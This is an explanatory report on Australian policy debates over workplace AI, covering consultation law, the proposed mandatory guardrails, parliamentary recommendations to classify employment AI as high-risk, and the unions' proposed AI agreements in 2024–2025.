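# Australian unions, workplace AI and the call to treat employment AI as high-risk

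## Workplace law and the proposed AI guardrails in 2024

Australian employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, draw up rosters, monitor staff and help choose whom to lay off. Much of this is automated decision-making (ADM), in which a computer system makes a decision or helps a person make one. Unions want enforceable rules for ADM and a say before employers introduce a system. Employer bodies have generally preferred to rely on existing laws. In February 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended treating AI used for hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, which would place it in a legal class of uses that carry extra duties because of the harm they can do. Whether Australia needs such a class depends a good deal on what the law already required.

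### Who regulates work

The federal Fair Work Act 2009 governs most private-sector employment. Under the Act, modern awards set minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation, and employers can make enterprise agreements with their own employees. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, sets the awards, approves the agreements and deals with disputes. Work health and safety (WHS) law is separate, and the states and territories make most of it. Every jurisdiction except Victoria has adopted the same model WHS laws, according to the Australian Government (2026), and Victoria's own law imposes similar duties.

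The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) is the national peak body of unions. Among employer groups, the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI) is a federation of chambers of commerce and industry associations. The Australian Industry Group represents employers across the economy and has its roots in manufacturing. The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia represents small firms, and the Business Council of Australia represents the largest ones. The Fair Work Commission (2025) consulted all of these except the Business Council as peak councils in October 2024, when it was rewriting the standard clauses for enterprise agreements.

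### When the duty to consult begins

Modern awards carry a standard clause on major workplace change. In the version the Fair Work Commission published in 2024, an employer's duties under the clause arise once it "makes a definite decision" to carry out a major change, including a change in technology, that is likely to have significant effects on employees. The employer must then notify employees who may be affected, along with any representatives they have, and start discussions as soon as practicable. The discussions must cover the change, its likely effects and ways to avoid or reduce the harmful ones. The employer must also supply the relevant information in writing, but can withhold confidential material if disclosure would be against its interests.

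The employer's duty to consult begins only after it has decided to introduce the system. It must "promptly consider" what employees raise, but it does not have to agree with them or get their agreement before going ahead. A union that opposes a scheduling algorithm can therefore use consultation to argue about how the employer introduces it, but not whether it should.

Whether the clause applies also depends on the kind of effect. It lists job losses, major changes in the workforce or the skills it needs, fewer job or promotion opportunities, reduced tenure, altered hours, retraining or transfer, and restructuring. An AI system that replaces a team plainly qualifies, but the clause is harder to apply to one that scores call-centre staff on their tone of voice without changing their jobs or hours. Because the list opens with the word "includes", a union could argue that other effects count,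 but monitoring and heavier workloads are not listed.

A separate clause on rosters applies earlier, when an employer "proposes" to change someone's regular roster or ordinary hours. The employer must ask how the change would affect the person's family and caring responsibilities. The clause does not cover people whose hours are irregular or unpredictable, including many casual workers.

In late 2024 the ACTU sought a similarly early trigger for consultation on major change. Every enterprise agreement must contain a consultation term, and Parliament had just given the Fair Work Commission the job of writing the model version, previously set by government regulations (ACTU, 2024). The unions wanted the duty to consult to begin when an employer "proposed" a major change. Other parties objected that this trigger was uncertain and would force consultation too early in planning. The Commission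 asked whether some wording could cover a proposal that was firm enough to be worth discussing but not yet decided.

It did not adopt one. The Fair Work Commission's *Model terms for enterprise agreements and copied State instruments* (2025) keeps a definite decision as the trigger for major change. However, the model term requires more of the discussion than the award clause does: the employer must give its reasons for the change, give "prompt and genuine consideration" to matters employees raise, and take reasonable steps to report back on the outcome.

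An employer and its workforce can bargain for earlier consultation. One agreement, which came before the Fair Work Commission in a dispute about automating the signal that clears a train to proceed, required consultation when the company "is considering" a major change. But a workforce needs bargaining strength to win such a clause, and the clause binds only one employer.

### Dismissal, safety and discrimination

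An employer can normally defeat an unfair dismissal claim by showing that a redundancy was genuine, but according to the law firm Workplace Law, that defence depends on having followed the consultation clause. An employer dismissing 15 or more people for economic, technological, structural or similar reasons must also notify the government and consult employees and unions.

Under work health and safety (WHS) law, a business must protect workers' health and safety, including their mental health, so far as is reasonably practicable, and must consult them about risks. Because this duty depends on risk, an intrusive monitoring system can trigger it even if no one loses their job. The Australian Government gives two examples of the hazards: an expectation that staff are "always on", and selective use of surveillance to manage performance. WHS duties also apply to designers and suppliers of equipment,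 including software, although in 2026 the national policy body, Safe Work Australia, was still examining whether the designers' duties properly cover AI.

The Fair Work Act also forbids employers from acting against someone because of a protected attribute such as race or sex, including by refusing to hire them. Once someone brings a claim, the employer has to prove that the attribute was not the reason. The same rules apply when the employer hands the decision to software, because the employer remains responsible for it. In practice, though, an applicant who never learns that software ranked them has little to base a claim on.

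### Surveillance and employee records

The law is patchiest on surveillance, which the Fair Work Act leaves largely to the states and territories. New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have statutes specifically on workplace surveillance and privacy, while Victoria relies on its more general Surveillance Devices Act 1999. A national retailer running the same monitoring software in every store can therefore face different rules in different states.

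The federal Privacy Act 1988 only partly fills this gap. It exempts a private-sector employer's handling of records about current and former employees where the handling relates directly to the employment relationship. Much of the data an AI management tool would use, such as performance scores and disciplinary notes, therefore falls outside the Act's main principles once the employer holds it. The exemption does not cover records about unsuccessful job applicants. Parliament kept the exemption when it passed amendments in late 2024, and in March 2026 the Australian Government was still considering what privacy reforms were needed and announced no change to it.

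### The September 2024 proposals paper

None of these laws was written with AI in mind, and most of them apply after something has gone wrong. The federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources made roughly this case for new law in its consultation paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), released on 5 September 2024. A temporary AI Expert Group, with expertise in law, ethics, technology and First Nations values, advised the department.

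The department distinguished developers, who build or adapt AI, from deployers, who put it to use. At work the deployer is usually the employer. The department observed that existing Australian law mostly places duties on deployers, who may have no way of knowing how a model was trained. Its examples of harm included a recruitment tool that Amazon had scrapped because it favoured men.

To decide whether a use of AI was high-risk, an organisation would have to weigh the risk of harm to:

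- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant to them
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law

The organisation would then assess for itself how severe and widespread those harms might be, with no numerical threshold to apply. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, would come under the rules however they were used, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

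Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would then face ten binding duties, the "mandatory guardrails":

1. Publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the law.
2. Identify the system's risks and reduce them.
3. Secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the system before release and monitor it in use.
5. Make sure people can understand the system, oversee it and step in.
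6. Tell people when AI helps decide something about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI made the content in front of them.
7. Give people whom the system harms a way to complain or contest the result.
8. Share information about data, models and risks along the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Assess the system against the other guardrails and certify that it complies.

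For a tool that ranks CVs, the company selling it would test it, document its training data and carry out the assessment before anyone used it. The employer would tell applicants that AI was involved, train the staff overseeing it, watch for new risks and handle complaints. If the employer retrained the tool on its own data, the tool might need a fresh assessment. The department asked for views on how much a deployer could alter a system before counting as a developer.

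The proposed guardrails contain little on consulting workers. The department called for open engagement with people a system might affect, and wrote under the second guardrail that "consideration should also be given to including workers" in assessing workplace AI. None of the ten headline duties requires an employer to consult its staff before adopting a system. A right to know about a decision and complain about it is useful, but it does not give workers the earlier say that the ACTU was seeking at the Commission.

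The department offered examples from employment for comment, not as draft law. It treated an automated CV scanner that determines someone's suitability for a job as high-risk. A rostering system could also be high-risk, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. So might a system that evaluates performance by tracking computer activity or movements on a factory floor, if the result affects someone's employment. Using attendance data to pre-fill payroll was unlikely to qualify.

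The department also asked whether a fixed list of high-risk uses would work better than principles, and described two foreign models. Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act covered decisions on "recruitment, referral, hiring, remuneration, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer or termination". The European Union's AI Act also covers monitoring workers' performance and behaviour, and allocating tasks according to personal traits. A list gives employers more certainty, but the department thought it could also capture harmless uses. The EU has exceptions for uses such as narrow procedural tasks.

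There were three options for turning the guardrails into law:

- **Amend existing laws one by one.** Each regulator would add the guardrails to its own field.
- **Pass a framework law.** It would hold common definitions and duties, but these would bind only where other statutes adopted them, and existing regulators would do the enforcing.
- **Pass a stand-alone AI Act.** It would apply across the economy, with an independent regulator to cover the gaps.

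The choice of option affects whether the guardrails would bind AI developers. The department warned that the first two options would be limited by the scope of existing statutes, so developers might not be covered. An AI Act could cover them directly but might overlap with laws such as the Fair Work Act, which the guardrails were meant to supplement, not replace.

Consultation closed on 4 October, and *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports 275 published submissions by mid-October. Not all of industry opposed the guardrails. The Australian Information Industry Association, a technology body that had taken part in the expert group, said in a media release that it wanted them in force before the next election (AIIA, 2024). The government later chose to build on existing laws instead.

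### The Senate committee's answer

The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence reported in November 2024. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reports that the committee's main recommendation was a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk AI, with a non-exhaustive list of named uses. This is close to the department's third option.

It had heard rather different accounts of AI's effect on work from employers and unions. The ACCI stressed productivity and cited an International Labour Organization estimate that only 2.3% of jobs worldwide could be fully automated with the technology of the time, while AI could boost 13%. The unions were at least as worried about the use of AI to manage workers as about job losses. The shop workers' union described rostering apps that bypass consultation and leave casual staff constantly checking their phones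 for shifts. The ACTU pointed to data showing that workplaces that gave workers a say in adopting AI reported fewer safety risks, such as long hours and heavy loads. This correlation supports the unions' case but doesn't prove it, because firms that consult may also be better run in other ways.

The committee mostly sided with the unions. In the relevant chapter of its report, the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, it objected to the department's payroll example because a payroll error can breach someone's rights and leave them short of money. It also argued that employment is a special case because employers have much more power and information than their employees. It recommended that the definition of high-risk AI clearly include any use affecting people's rights at work.

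The committee's proposal to treat employment AI as high-risk is very broad, because nearly every personnel system affects some right at work. Payroll mistakes do real damage, but the committee did not say whether a simple leave calculator should be subject to all ten guardrails.

The committee's other proposal on workplace risk was to extend WHS law to the adoption of AI. Employers would have a positive duty to find and reduce the risks, and to consult workers about them. The existing safety framework lets workers stop work when they face a serious and imminent danger, a stronger power than anything in the major-change clause. Unions and two Australian technology companies, Trellis Data and Quintessence Labs, backed the proposal. The committee also recommended thorough consultation with unions and employers on any further regulation. Because it lacked time, it left job losses, algorithmic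 management and possible new rights against surveillance to the House of Representatives committee that was already examining them.

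## The House inquiry and its case for a high-risk class

The senators had left these questions to the House Standing Committee on Employment, Education and Training, chaired by Labor MP Lisa Chesters. The committee adopted an inquiry into the digital transformation of workplaces on 9 April 2024, after a referral from Tony Burke, then Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations. According to the *Introduction* to its report, the committee received 66 submissions, held 11 public hearings and made two site visits in Melbourne, to a Woolworths distribution centre and a data centre.

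The committee tabled its report, *The Future of Work*, on 11 February 2025, with 21 recommendations. In the *Foreword*, Chesters mentions no dissent from members of the Liberal–National Coalition, then in opposition, though dissent would not normally appear in a foreword. The committee's recommendations do not bind the Australian Government, which did not reply until March 2026.

### The first recommendation

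The committee's first recommendation was that the government should:

- classify AI systems as high-risk when organisations use them for employment-related purposes, including "recruitment, referral, hiring, remuneration, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer or termination"
- bring in the mandatory guardrails that the industry department had proposed for high-risk AI
- bring more industry representatives into the department's AI Expert Group, particularly from high-risk industries

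The nine uses match word for word the list in Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the department had quoted in its proposals paper. The bill had lapsed when Canada's parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

Rostering, task allocation and monitoring are not on the list. This is a little odd, because the inquiry's terms of reference, which the Copyright Agency (2024) reproduced in *Parliamentary Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces*, covered effects on rostering and work intensity as well as hiring and wage setting. One could still argue from the word "including" that a rostering system has an employment-related purpose. But employers would not know whether such systems counted as high-risk until whoever drafted the law settled the point.

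Other recommendations do cover rostering and monitoring. The committee wanted a WHS code of practice that would limit the use of AI and ADM where it threatens workers' mental health. It also wanted meaningful consultation and openness about surveillance, and more consistent state and territory protections against excessive monitoring. These measures would mostly bind employers. Unless rostering software also counted as high-risk, the guardrails would not require the company selling it to test or certify it.

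### Changes to employment and privacy law

Several other recommendations would change the Fair Work Act. The committee asked the government to make sure the Act covers decisions made with AI and ADM, and that employers remain liable for them. Every organisation using such systems would have to tell its workers, job applicants and customers. Workers would get a legal right to an explanation. Employers could not leave final decisions, especially those about personnel, to a system without any human oversight.

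These duties would apply to automated decision-making as well as AI, whether or not a system was high-risk. For example, an employer using a simple scoring formula to choose people for redundancy would have to disclose it even if the formula fell outside the legal definition of AI.

The committee recommended banning high-risk uses of worker data, including disclosures to technology developers, and the sale of workers' personal data to third parties. The Fair Work Commission would handle privacy disputes. Developers and employers would have to take measures against algorithmic bias (skewed results caused by a system's data or design), and regular independent audits would be mandatory.

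Employers would also have stronger duties to consult workers "before, during, and after" they introduce a technology, including on whether it is fit for purpose and whether it unduly disadvantages workers. The recommendation does not specify whether "before" means before the employer decides to adopt the technology or before it switches the system on. The committee's comments suggest the earlier stage, since it wrote that consultation should help determine whether change is necessary at all. The ACTU had failed to win a similar requirement at the Fair Work Commission a few months earlier.

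Much of the rest is about support, such as training, grants and advice for small firms, and public information campaigns.

### Evidence on hiring and promotion

The evidence for the proposed high-risk class is strongest on recruitment. In the chapter *Additional challenges*, the committee explained that Amazon had trained its abandoned recruitment tool on ten years of applications for technical jobs, where men were heavily over-represented. The tool reportedly learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's" or the name of a women's college.

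In an Australian case, the Merit Protection Commissioner, who reviews employment decisions in the federal public service, found unintended problems with AI and automated selection in large-scale recruitment for senior positions at Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. Several promotions were overturned because they failed the merit test. This shows that automated selection can go wrong even where formal merit rules apply. The review process worked as a safeguard here, but most private-sector workers have no comparable right to have a promotion reviewed.

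The researcher Natalie Sheard studied businesses that used AI to hire and found that they did not understand the risks and limits of their systems, made no comprehensive risk assessments, set up no framework for monitoring and did not properly tell applicants about the AI. The guardrails are aimed at exactly these problems. The committee gave no sample size, so it is hard to tell how common these failures are among the third of Australian employers that it said use such technologies in recruitment.

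An employer that uses software to assess video interviews could introduce bias even if it had never discriminated in its past hiring. Basic Rights Queensland, a legal advice service, described women with certain disabilities losing points because software had assessed their speech and facial expressions.

The evidence is thinner for some of the other uses on the list. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, the state's peak union body, said that employers use inferences from worker data to deny people pay rises or push them out. Neither the chapter on surveillance nor *Additional challenges* describes an AI system deciding an apprenticeship or a transfer. This gap is a weak reason to leave those uses out, since an employer could use the same ranking software for transfers as for job applications. But the committee included them by extending its concern about hiring, not because it had documented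 harm.

### Evidence on surveillance and rosters

Some of the most detailed testimony was about uses that the first recommendation does not name. Nicole McPherson, national assistant secretary of the Finance Sector Union, said that employers monitor nearly everything finance staff do at work, including the length of calls, keystrokes and activity on Microsoft Teams. Her union also described software that scores recorded calls, according to the committee's *Data, privacy and surveillance*. If a customer remarks that "unfortunately" the weather isn't great, the software can rate the conversation as negative because of that word, and the worker is then accountable for the rating.

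McPherson also told the committee about an insurer that used AI to change rosters but could not explain to union members which data the changes were based on or why they were necessary. The case illustrates a gap in consultation law, because an employer can hold every meeting the law requires and still be unable to explain the changes it is consulting on.

Fiona Macdonald of the Centre for Future Work described home-care workers who clock on and off for each task while software tracks their routes. AI alerts a supervisor when it detects a possible mistake. Perhaps no one loses a job or hours under such a system, so the standard clause on major change might not apply.

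The most serious claim came from the Transport Workers' Union, which said that 18 gig-economy transport workers had died since 2018 and blamed the deaths on pressure from AI management. The committee did not compare these deaths with death rates among other drivers or show how many of them software-set deadlines had contributed to. The testimony is a strong reason to investigate how delivery platforms set deadlines, but it doesn't establish how many deaths AI caused.

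It is also hard to say how widespread intrusive monitoring is. The committee cited surveys suggesting that 60–70% of workplaces use digital surveillance, but such surveillance can include protecting property and checking safety as well as logging keystrokes. The Victorian Trades Hall Council itself accepted surveillance of work processes as legitimate, but objected to employers collecting information about workers' health, private lives or attitudes to management.

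Some of the worst examples had little to do with AI. During industrial action at a Queensland mine in 2017, agents followed workers and filmed them at home and with their families. Robodebt, the government scheme that wrongly calculated debts for welfare recipients, used what the public sector union called a "very simple automated process". Staff raised concerns about it without success. A class limited to AI might not cover a system like Robodebt. The proposed Fair Work Act duties fit this evidence better because they also cover automated decision-making.

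### Consultation and job losses

Alysia Blackham, an associate professor, told the committee that many workers do not know their employer uses automated decision-making or surveillance until it has affected them or they have lost their jobs. It also remained unsettled whether introducing AI counts as a major change. The employer decides first, and workers who disagree have to take a dispute to the Fair Work Commission.

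The ACCI defended this arrangement as part of an employer's right to manage its business. But even the Business Council told the committee that failing to consult would have consequences for an organisation's performance and reputation. If so, employers have their own reasons to consult, and the disagreement is about whether the law should make them do it earlier, which the guardrails would not settle.

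The committee acknowledged that there was not enough data to verify or refute workers' fears that AI would displace them. It cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could eliminate 300 million jobs, and a World Economic Forum forecast that AI would displace up to 75 million jobs and create 133 million.

The missing data only slightly weakens the case for the high-risk class, because the guardrails would regulate how an organisation tests and uses a system. They would not stop an organisation from replacing staff with a system that works well. To address job losses, the committee recommended encouraging employers to retrain people and assess how new technology affects workers.

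### A CV-screening tool under the proposals

Suppose a retailer buys a tool that scores 1,000 job applications and shows its recruiters the best 50. The tool learned from past hiring decisions, as Amazon's did, and gives women lower scores. The committee's recommendations would add employment-law duties to those in the guardrails:

| Stage | Guardrails | Employment-law and bias duties |
|---|---|---|
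| Before sale | The seller tests the tool, checks its data and certifies that it complies | The seller takes measures against bias |
| Before adoption | The retailer plans how it will manage the risks | The retailer consults its workers on whether the tool is fit for purpose |
| Application | The retailer tells applicants that AI helps make the decision | The retailer discloses the tool, whether or not it is high-risk |
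| Rejection | An applicant can complain or contest the result | An applicant can seek an explanation, and the retailer is liable for the decision |
| Continued use | The retailer monitors the tool and keeps records | Independent auditors check regularly for bias |

If the seller compares scores for similar men and women, it may find the problem before anyone uses the tool. If it misses the problem, a rejected woman would still be better off than under the law as it stood in 2024, because she would know that software had ranked her and could ask why. But she might learn only that the tool gave weight to her work history and education, which sounds reasonable, without finding out that it scores women lower. Detecting that difference takes data on many applicants, so the audits matter more here than the right to an explanation.

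A weak point of the proposed ban is that it covers only final decisions made without any human oversight. The recruiters choose whom to hire from the 50 applications they read, but the tool has in effect already rejected the other 950. The committee did not say whether someone would have to look at those too.

Consultation would do little for the applicants, since the retailer would consult its existing staff. It could still be useful, because experienced recruiters may notice that good candidates have stopped appearing.

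Because this bias is against women, the retailer already has a positive duty under the Sex Discrimination Act 1984 to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate it, without waiting for a complaint. At Blackham's urging, the committee recommended extending that duty to every attribute the Fair Work Act protects. The duty would then also apply to a tool that marked down older applicants.

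If the seller kept the training data secret, the retailer might be liable for a fault it had no way to find. Sheard argued that everyone involved should share responsibility. The committee thought it unclear whether the Fair Work Act's provisions on accessories, meaning people or companies involved in someone else's breach, could apply to a developer. The guardrails would bind the seller directly, which employment law may not do.

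### Comparison with the European Union

The European Union's AI Act would treat the same CV tool as high-risk. The Act's employment category also covers monitoring and some task allocation, so it matches the evidence the Australian committee heard better than the Canadian list does. The committee did not propose an equivalent of the EU's exceptions for minor uses.

The committee drew on the EU Act mainly for the right to an explanation, which it described as a worker's right to understand how a system used data to produce an output and how that output contributed to a decision. The EU right applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, but the committee proposed it for workplace AI and ADM generally. The committee also went further on consultation, since the EU Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work but does not itself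 require them to consult.

When the committee reported, the EU's duties for high-risk employment systems were not due to start until 2 August 2026. The committee could borrow the EU's legal design, but it had no evidence of how well the duties worked in practice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### Business and union reactions

The largest business groups rejected the report within days. Andrew McKellar, chief executive of the ACCI, called its recommendations "unbalanced and impractical", as Wilson and Doraisamy (2025) reported in *Future of Work report ‘unbalanced and impractical’, say business lobby groups*. He said employers were already struggling with complex new industrial relations laws, and that the proposals would discourage them from using AI.

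The ACCI objected more specifically to classifying all employment AI as high-risk. *Concerns about overly restrictive AI regulations in ‘Future of Work’ report*, a summary by its Western Australian member, CCIWA, contrasts this classification with the department's approach, in which an organisation would first assess a system's likely effects. The ACCI had a point because training is on the committee's list, so a program that suggests training videos could face the same ten guardrails as one that selects people for dismissal. However, CV screening would be high-risk under either approach, because the department itself gave it as an example.

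The ACCI also argued that the Fair Work Act already dealt with the risks of ADM, and that giving the Fair Work Commission a role in privacy would cause unnecessary disputes. The first argument is partly right, since the Act's ban on discrimination covers decisions made with software. But the ban does not require employers to disclose the software, and it does not specify when they must consult.

Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council, was mainly concerned about union power. In Information Age's *Employers push back against AI workplace rules*, he accused unions of seeking a broad power to veto new technologies and warned this would make Australia less attractive to investors. None of the 21 recommendations contains a veto, but longer consultation could still delay a project, and the committee accepted that consultation has significant costs for businesses. Brookes reports in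 *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules* that Black also said no one had made the case for changing awards or employee entitlements.

These objections rested on an argument about productivity. The committee's *Opportunities* records the Business Council's evidence that Australia's productivity growth over the previous decade was the slowest in 60 years. The *Submission to the Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024) from the AIIA, a technology industry group, likewise supported responsible uptake as a way to raise productivity. However, the Tech Council of Australia agreed that full automation should not replace human decisions in high-risk situations that could significantly affect people's lives or rights.

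Job seekers may be less worried about AI in hiring than the unions are. In a survey by the software-review company Capterra, which Information Age also reported, 74% of Australian job seekers thought AI was less biased than humans in evaluating candidates. This measures trust in the tools, not whether they are fair. The survey also found that 59% were more likely to apply if an advertisement said that humans make all the hiring decisions.

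The committee had anticipated much of the business case. It accepted that regulation could stifle innovation and create barriers for firms, but thought that clear rules would also give them certainty and help build public trust. It did not think that relying on developers and deployers to limit the risks was enough. *Update Fair Work Act to cover AI and automation, report says* (Doraisamy, 2025) quotes the committee as writing that putting innovation ahead of a safe and fair workplace meant "overestimating the proposed benefits and underestimating the immense risks".

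Unions welcomed the inquiry's report. The Finance Sector Union supported controls on AI in high-risk settings along with new limits on surveillance. In the ACTU's *New report on AI recommends stronger rights and protections for workers* (2025), assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell said there should be "no decision about us without us", and that bosses should be accountable for decisions they make with AI. With a federal election approaching, Mitchell also used the report to attack the Coalition's workplace policies. The ACTU welcomed the proposals on surveillance, worker data, consultation and employer liability, but its statement did not mention the high-risk class or the guardrails.

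## The unions' proposed AI agreements and the August 2025 roundtable

The ACTU released its own plan on 29 July 2025. Labor had won re-election in May, and the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had invited business, union and community leaders to an Economic Reform Roundtable in Canberra from 19 to 21 August. The meeting was mainly about productivity, so the unions had to argue that rules on workplace AI would benefit the economy as well as workers.

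### The plan of 29 July

Every employer introducing AI would have to reach an AI Implementation Agreement with its workforce. As set out in the ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025), the agreements would be enforceable and would include:

- guarantees about job security
- skills development and retraining
- openness about how the employer uses the technology
- privacy protections, including limits on collecting and using data

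An employer without an agreement would be ineligible for government funding, such as research and development incentives or government contracts. The ACTU also wanted a national AI Act and a National AI Authority to back the agreements.

Unlike the high-risk class that the House committee wanted, the agreements would put duties only on employers and would cover new AI technologies in general. The proposed Act might have covered developers too, but the ACTU did not say what it would contain.

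The unions saw little use in separating risky workplace AI from the rest. In October 2024 the ACTU told the industry department that AI affecting work "in any manner" is by its nature high-risk. That definition covers even a tool that transcribes meetings. The mining lobby later quoted the statement in the Minerals Council of Australia's *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025).

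### Consultation, agreement and refusal

The ACTU said its proposed agreements would "compel employers to consult with their staff" before introducing AI. It also said employers would have to reach an agreement, which is a stronger requirement because it needs the workforce's consent. Consultation alone leaves the decision with the employer.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants AI rostering software, and its staff will accept it only if nobody loses hours. The chain refuses. If it only has to consult, it can now buy the software. If it has to reach agreement, what happens next depends on rules that the ACTU did not spell out:

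- If the law bars the chain from going ahead, the staff have a veto.
- If the Fair Work Commission can settle the terms, the tribunal has the last word.
- If the only penalty is lost funding, the chain can go ahead and accept the loss. That would hardly trouble a retailer with no government contracts, but it could ruin a firm that lives on them.

The policy that the ACTU's congress adopted a year earlier, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests the second option. In it, unions called for consultation before final decisions, a right "to not just be consulted but to participate in decision making", and clear power for the tribunal to arbitrate disputes about AI's impact on work. But the policy predates the proposed agreements, and the ACTU did not say in July whether arbitration would apply to them.

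The demand for a right to refuse AI comes from the same policy. Workers in fields where AI would be inappropriate or too risky "should have the right to reject its use completely, in the public interest". The only example given is medical decision-making, where refusal looks a lot like ordinary professional judgement. Another clause calls more loosely for removing any barriers to workers deciding how they work with technology. The policy does not specify whether workers would refuse individually, by a vote or through their union. The ACTU left the right to refuse out of its July announcement.

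The proposal also left open which tools would count as AI, whether a software update would need a new agreement, whether small businesses would be exempt, and who would sign for a workforce with no union members. A guarantee about job security could mean no redundancies, or just a promise to try redeployment first.

### The employers' objections

Innes Willox, chief executive of the Australian Industry Group, wanted the government to give the plan "short shrift". According to *ACTU's AI ultimatum sets stage for showdown at productivity summit* (O'Neill, 2025), he said it would bury industry in red tape, stifle innovation and let unions determine "whether and in what ways" industry could adopt AI. He called the plan a "stalking horse" for giving union officials more power at work, and feared that the roundtable would lead to more workplace laws that damage productivity.

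Willox said worker involvement would be beneficial in some cases, but that in others it "simply isn't feasible, let alone desirable", according to HRD's *Ai Group critical of union push for AI agreements*. For example, a company under cyberattack cannot negotiate for a month before switching on a defensive tool. Such cases are a good argument for exceptions, but a weaker one against consulting staff about a rostering system that takes a year to buy and install. On job guarantees, Willox said that "you can't regulate a job into existence".

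He particularly criticised the funding penalty, which he said would "weaponise" government procurement and use public money to prop up businesses that make deals with unions. The penalty is probably the weakest part of the plan. A small laboratory could lose support for its research for not signing an agreement about its scheduling app, while a large employer that takes no public money would not be affected.

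The Minerals Council later supported the "stalking horse" argument by pointing to a 1984 test case, the origin of the rule that consultation starts after a definite decision. The ACTU argued in that case for an earlier start, which the tribunal rejected as impractical. The unions therefore wanted this power long before AI became a workplace concern. That counts against any claim that AI alone makes the change necessary, but it leaves open whether the tribunal was right and whether its reasoning still holds for systems that are hard to alter once an employer has bought them.

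The Minerals Council of Australia also warned that unions could use litigation to delay any proposal they disliked, including proposals about technology other than AI. The July plan covered only AI, although the House committee's recommendation on consultation applied to new technology generally.

### The unions' reply

The ACTU replied that AI works better when workers help introduce it. Assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell said that people would not embrace AI if it put their jobs at risk, and that employers needed workers' knowledge and experience to use it well. He also argued that good employers were already consulting properly, and that the agreements would protect them by holding their competitors to the same standard.

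This is plausible. Call-centre staff know which questions a chatbot gets wrong, and they have little reason to help improve it if they expect it to replace them. But the ACTU cited only unnamed "research" in July. A week later, its *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* (2025) again referred to academic research and best-practice examples without naming any. The data the ACTU had given the Senate inquiry was about safety risks, not productivity.

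Even good evidence that consultation helps would not be enough to justify compulsory agreements, because an employer that signs one only because the law requires it might not get the same results as one that chose to involve its staff.

### Evidence on productivity and jobs

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, strengthened the employers' case in early August. Its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), estimated that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade. Pollock (2025), in *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*, gives the productivity gains behind this estimate. Multifactor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its labour and capital combined, would rise by more than 2.3% over the decade, and labour productivity would rise by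 about 4.3%.

That is roughly 0.4% a year, or about a third of the 1.2% annual productivity growth that Treasury assumes over the long term. The gain would be useful but would not solve Australia's productivity problem on its own.

The estimate is also very uncertain. The Productivity Commission reached it by examining the evidence behind existing studies, whose estimates ranged from 0.5% to 13% over a decade, according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. Jathan Sadowski, a lecturer at Monash University, was more sceptical. He said in Michael West Media's *AI not a 'straightforward' fix for ailing productivity* (2025) that AI changes work but doesn't straightforwardly make it more efficient.

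The Productivity Commission wanted the government to pause its work on the mandatory guardrails and to use AI-specific regulation only "as a last resort", according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. It thought existing laws should come first, because poorly designed regulation could hold back adoption. But an estimate of what AI might add to the economy doesn't measure how much of that gain a particular rule would prevent. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney argued instead, in its *HTI submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), that Australia might miss many of AI's benefits without proactive regulation.

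The ACTU's plan includes a new AI Act, which the Productivity Commission wanted to avoid. The ACTU's proposed duty to consult earlier fits a little better with the Commission's preference for existing laws, because it could go into the Fair Work Act and apply to any technology.

The evidence on jobs partly supported both sides. On 14 August, Jobs and Skills Australia, the federal agency that advises on workforce needs, published *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), which found that generative AI is more likely to augment jobs than replace them. The agency estimated that 87% of current jobs are more exposed to augmentation than to automation, a figure an assistant minister quoted in Treasury's *Fair work in the age of AI* (2025).

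Exposure measures what the technology could do to the work, not how many people will be laid off. If AI lets four people do the work of five, all five jobs have been augmented, but the employer may still cut one. The agency cautioned that the effect on the labour market would depend on how and where employers use AI and on what happens to the productivity gains, both of which the unions wanted to bargain over.

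It also found that many workers were already using AI tools independently, which is a problem for the ACTU's plan. An agreement that applies when an employer introduces AI would not obviously cover a clerk who had been pasting documents into a chatbot for months.

### The AI session

The roundtable discussed AI on the afternoon of 20 August, in a session of two hours and twenty minutes that also covered innovation. The planning documents in Treasury's *Economic Reform Roundtable* (2025) include an agenda and seating plans. The plan for this session had seats for four ACTU officials, including Mitchell and the secretary, Sally McManus, and for the heads of the Business Council, the ACCI, the Australian Industry Group and the small business council. It also had seats for Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council, and Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank.

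The agenda included opportunities, priorities, regulatory settings and infrastructure for AI. It noted that workers were most likely to benefit if they had training, but did not list consultation as a topic.

The discussions took place behind closed doors, so most of what is known about them comes from participants' later comments. Both sides had expected a fight, but in Shteyman's *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal*, McManus said there was "a lot of common ground", since nobody wanted AI to destroy jobs or take creative work without payment. In the same article, Willox said he had pointed out that business owners also faced "their own future or extinction". McManus still wanted an AI Act but said the unions cared more about a fair outcome than a specific mechanism, which suggested they might compromise on the agreements.

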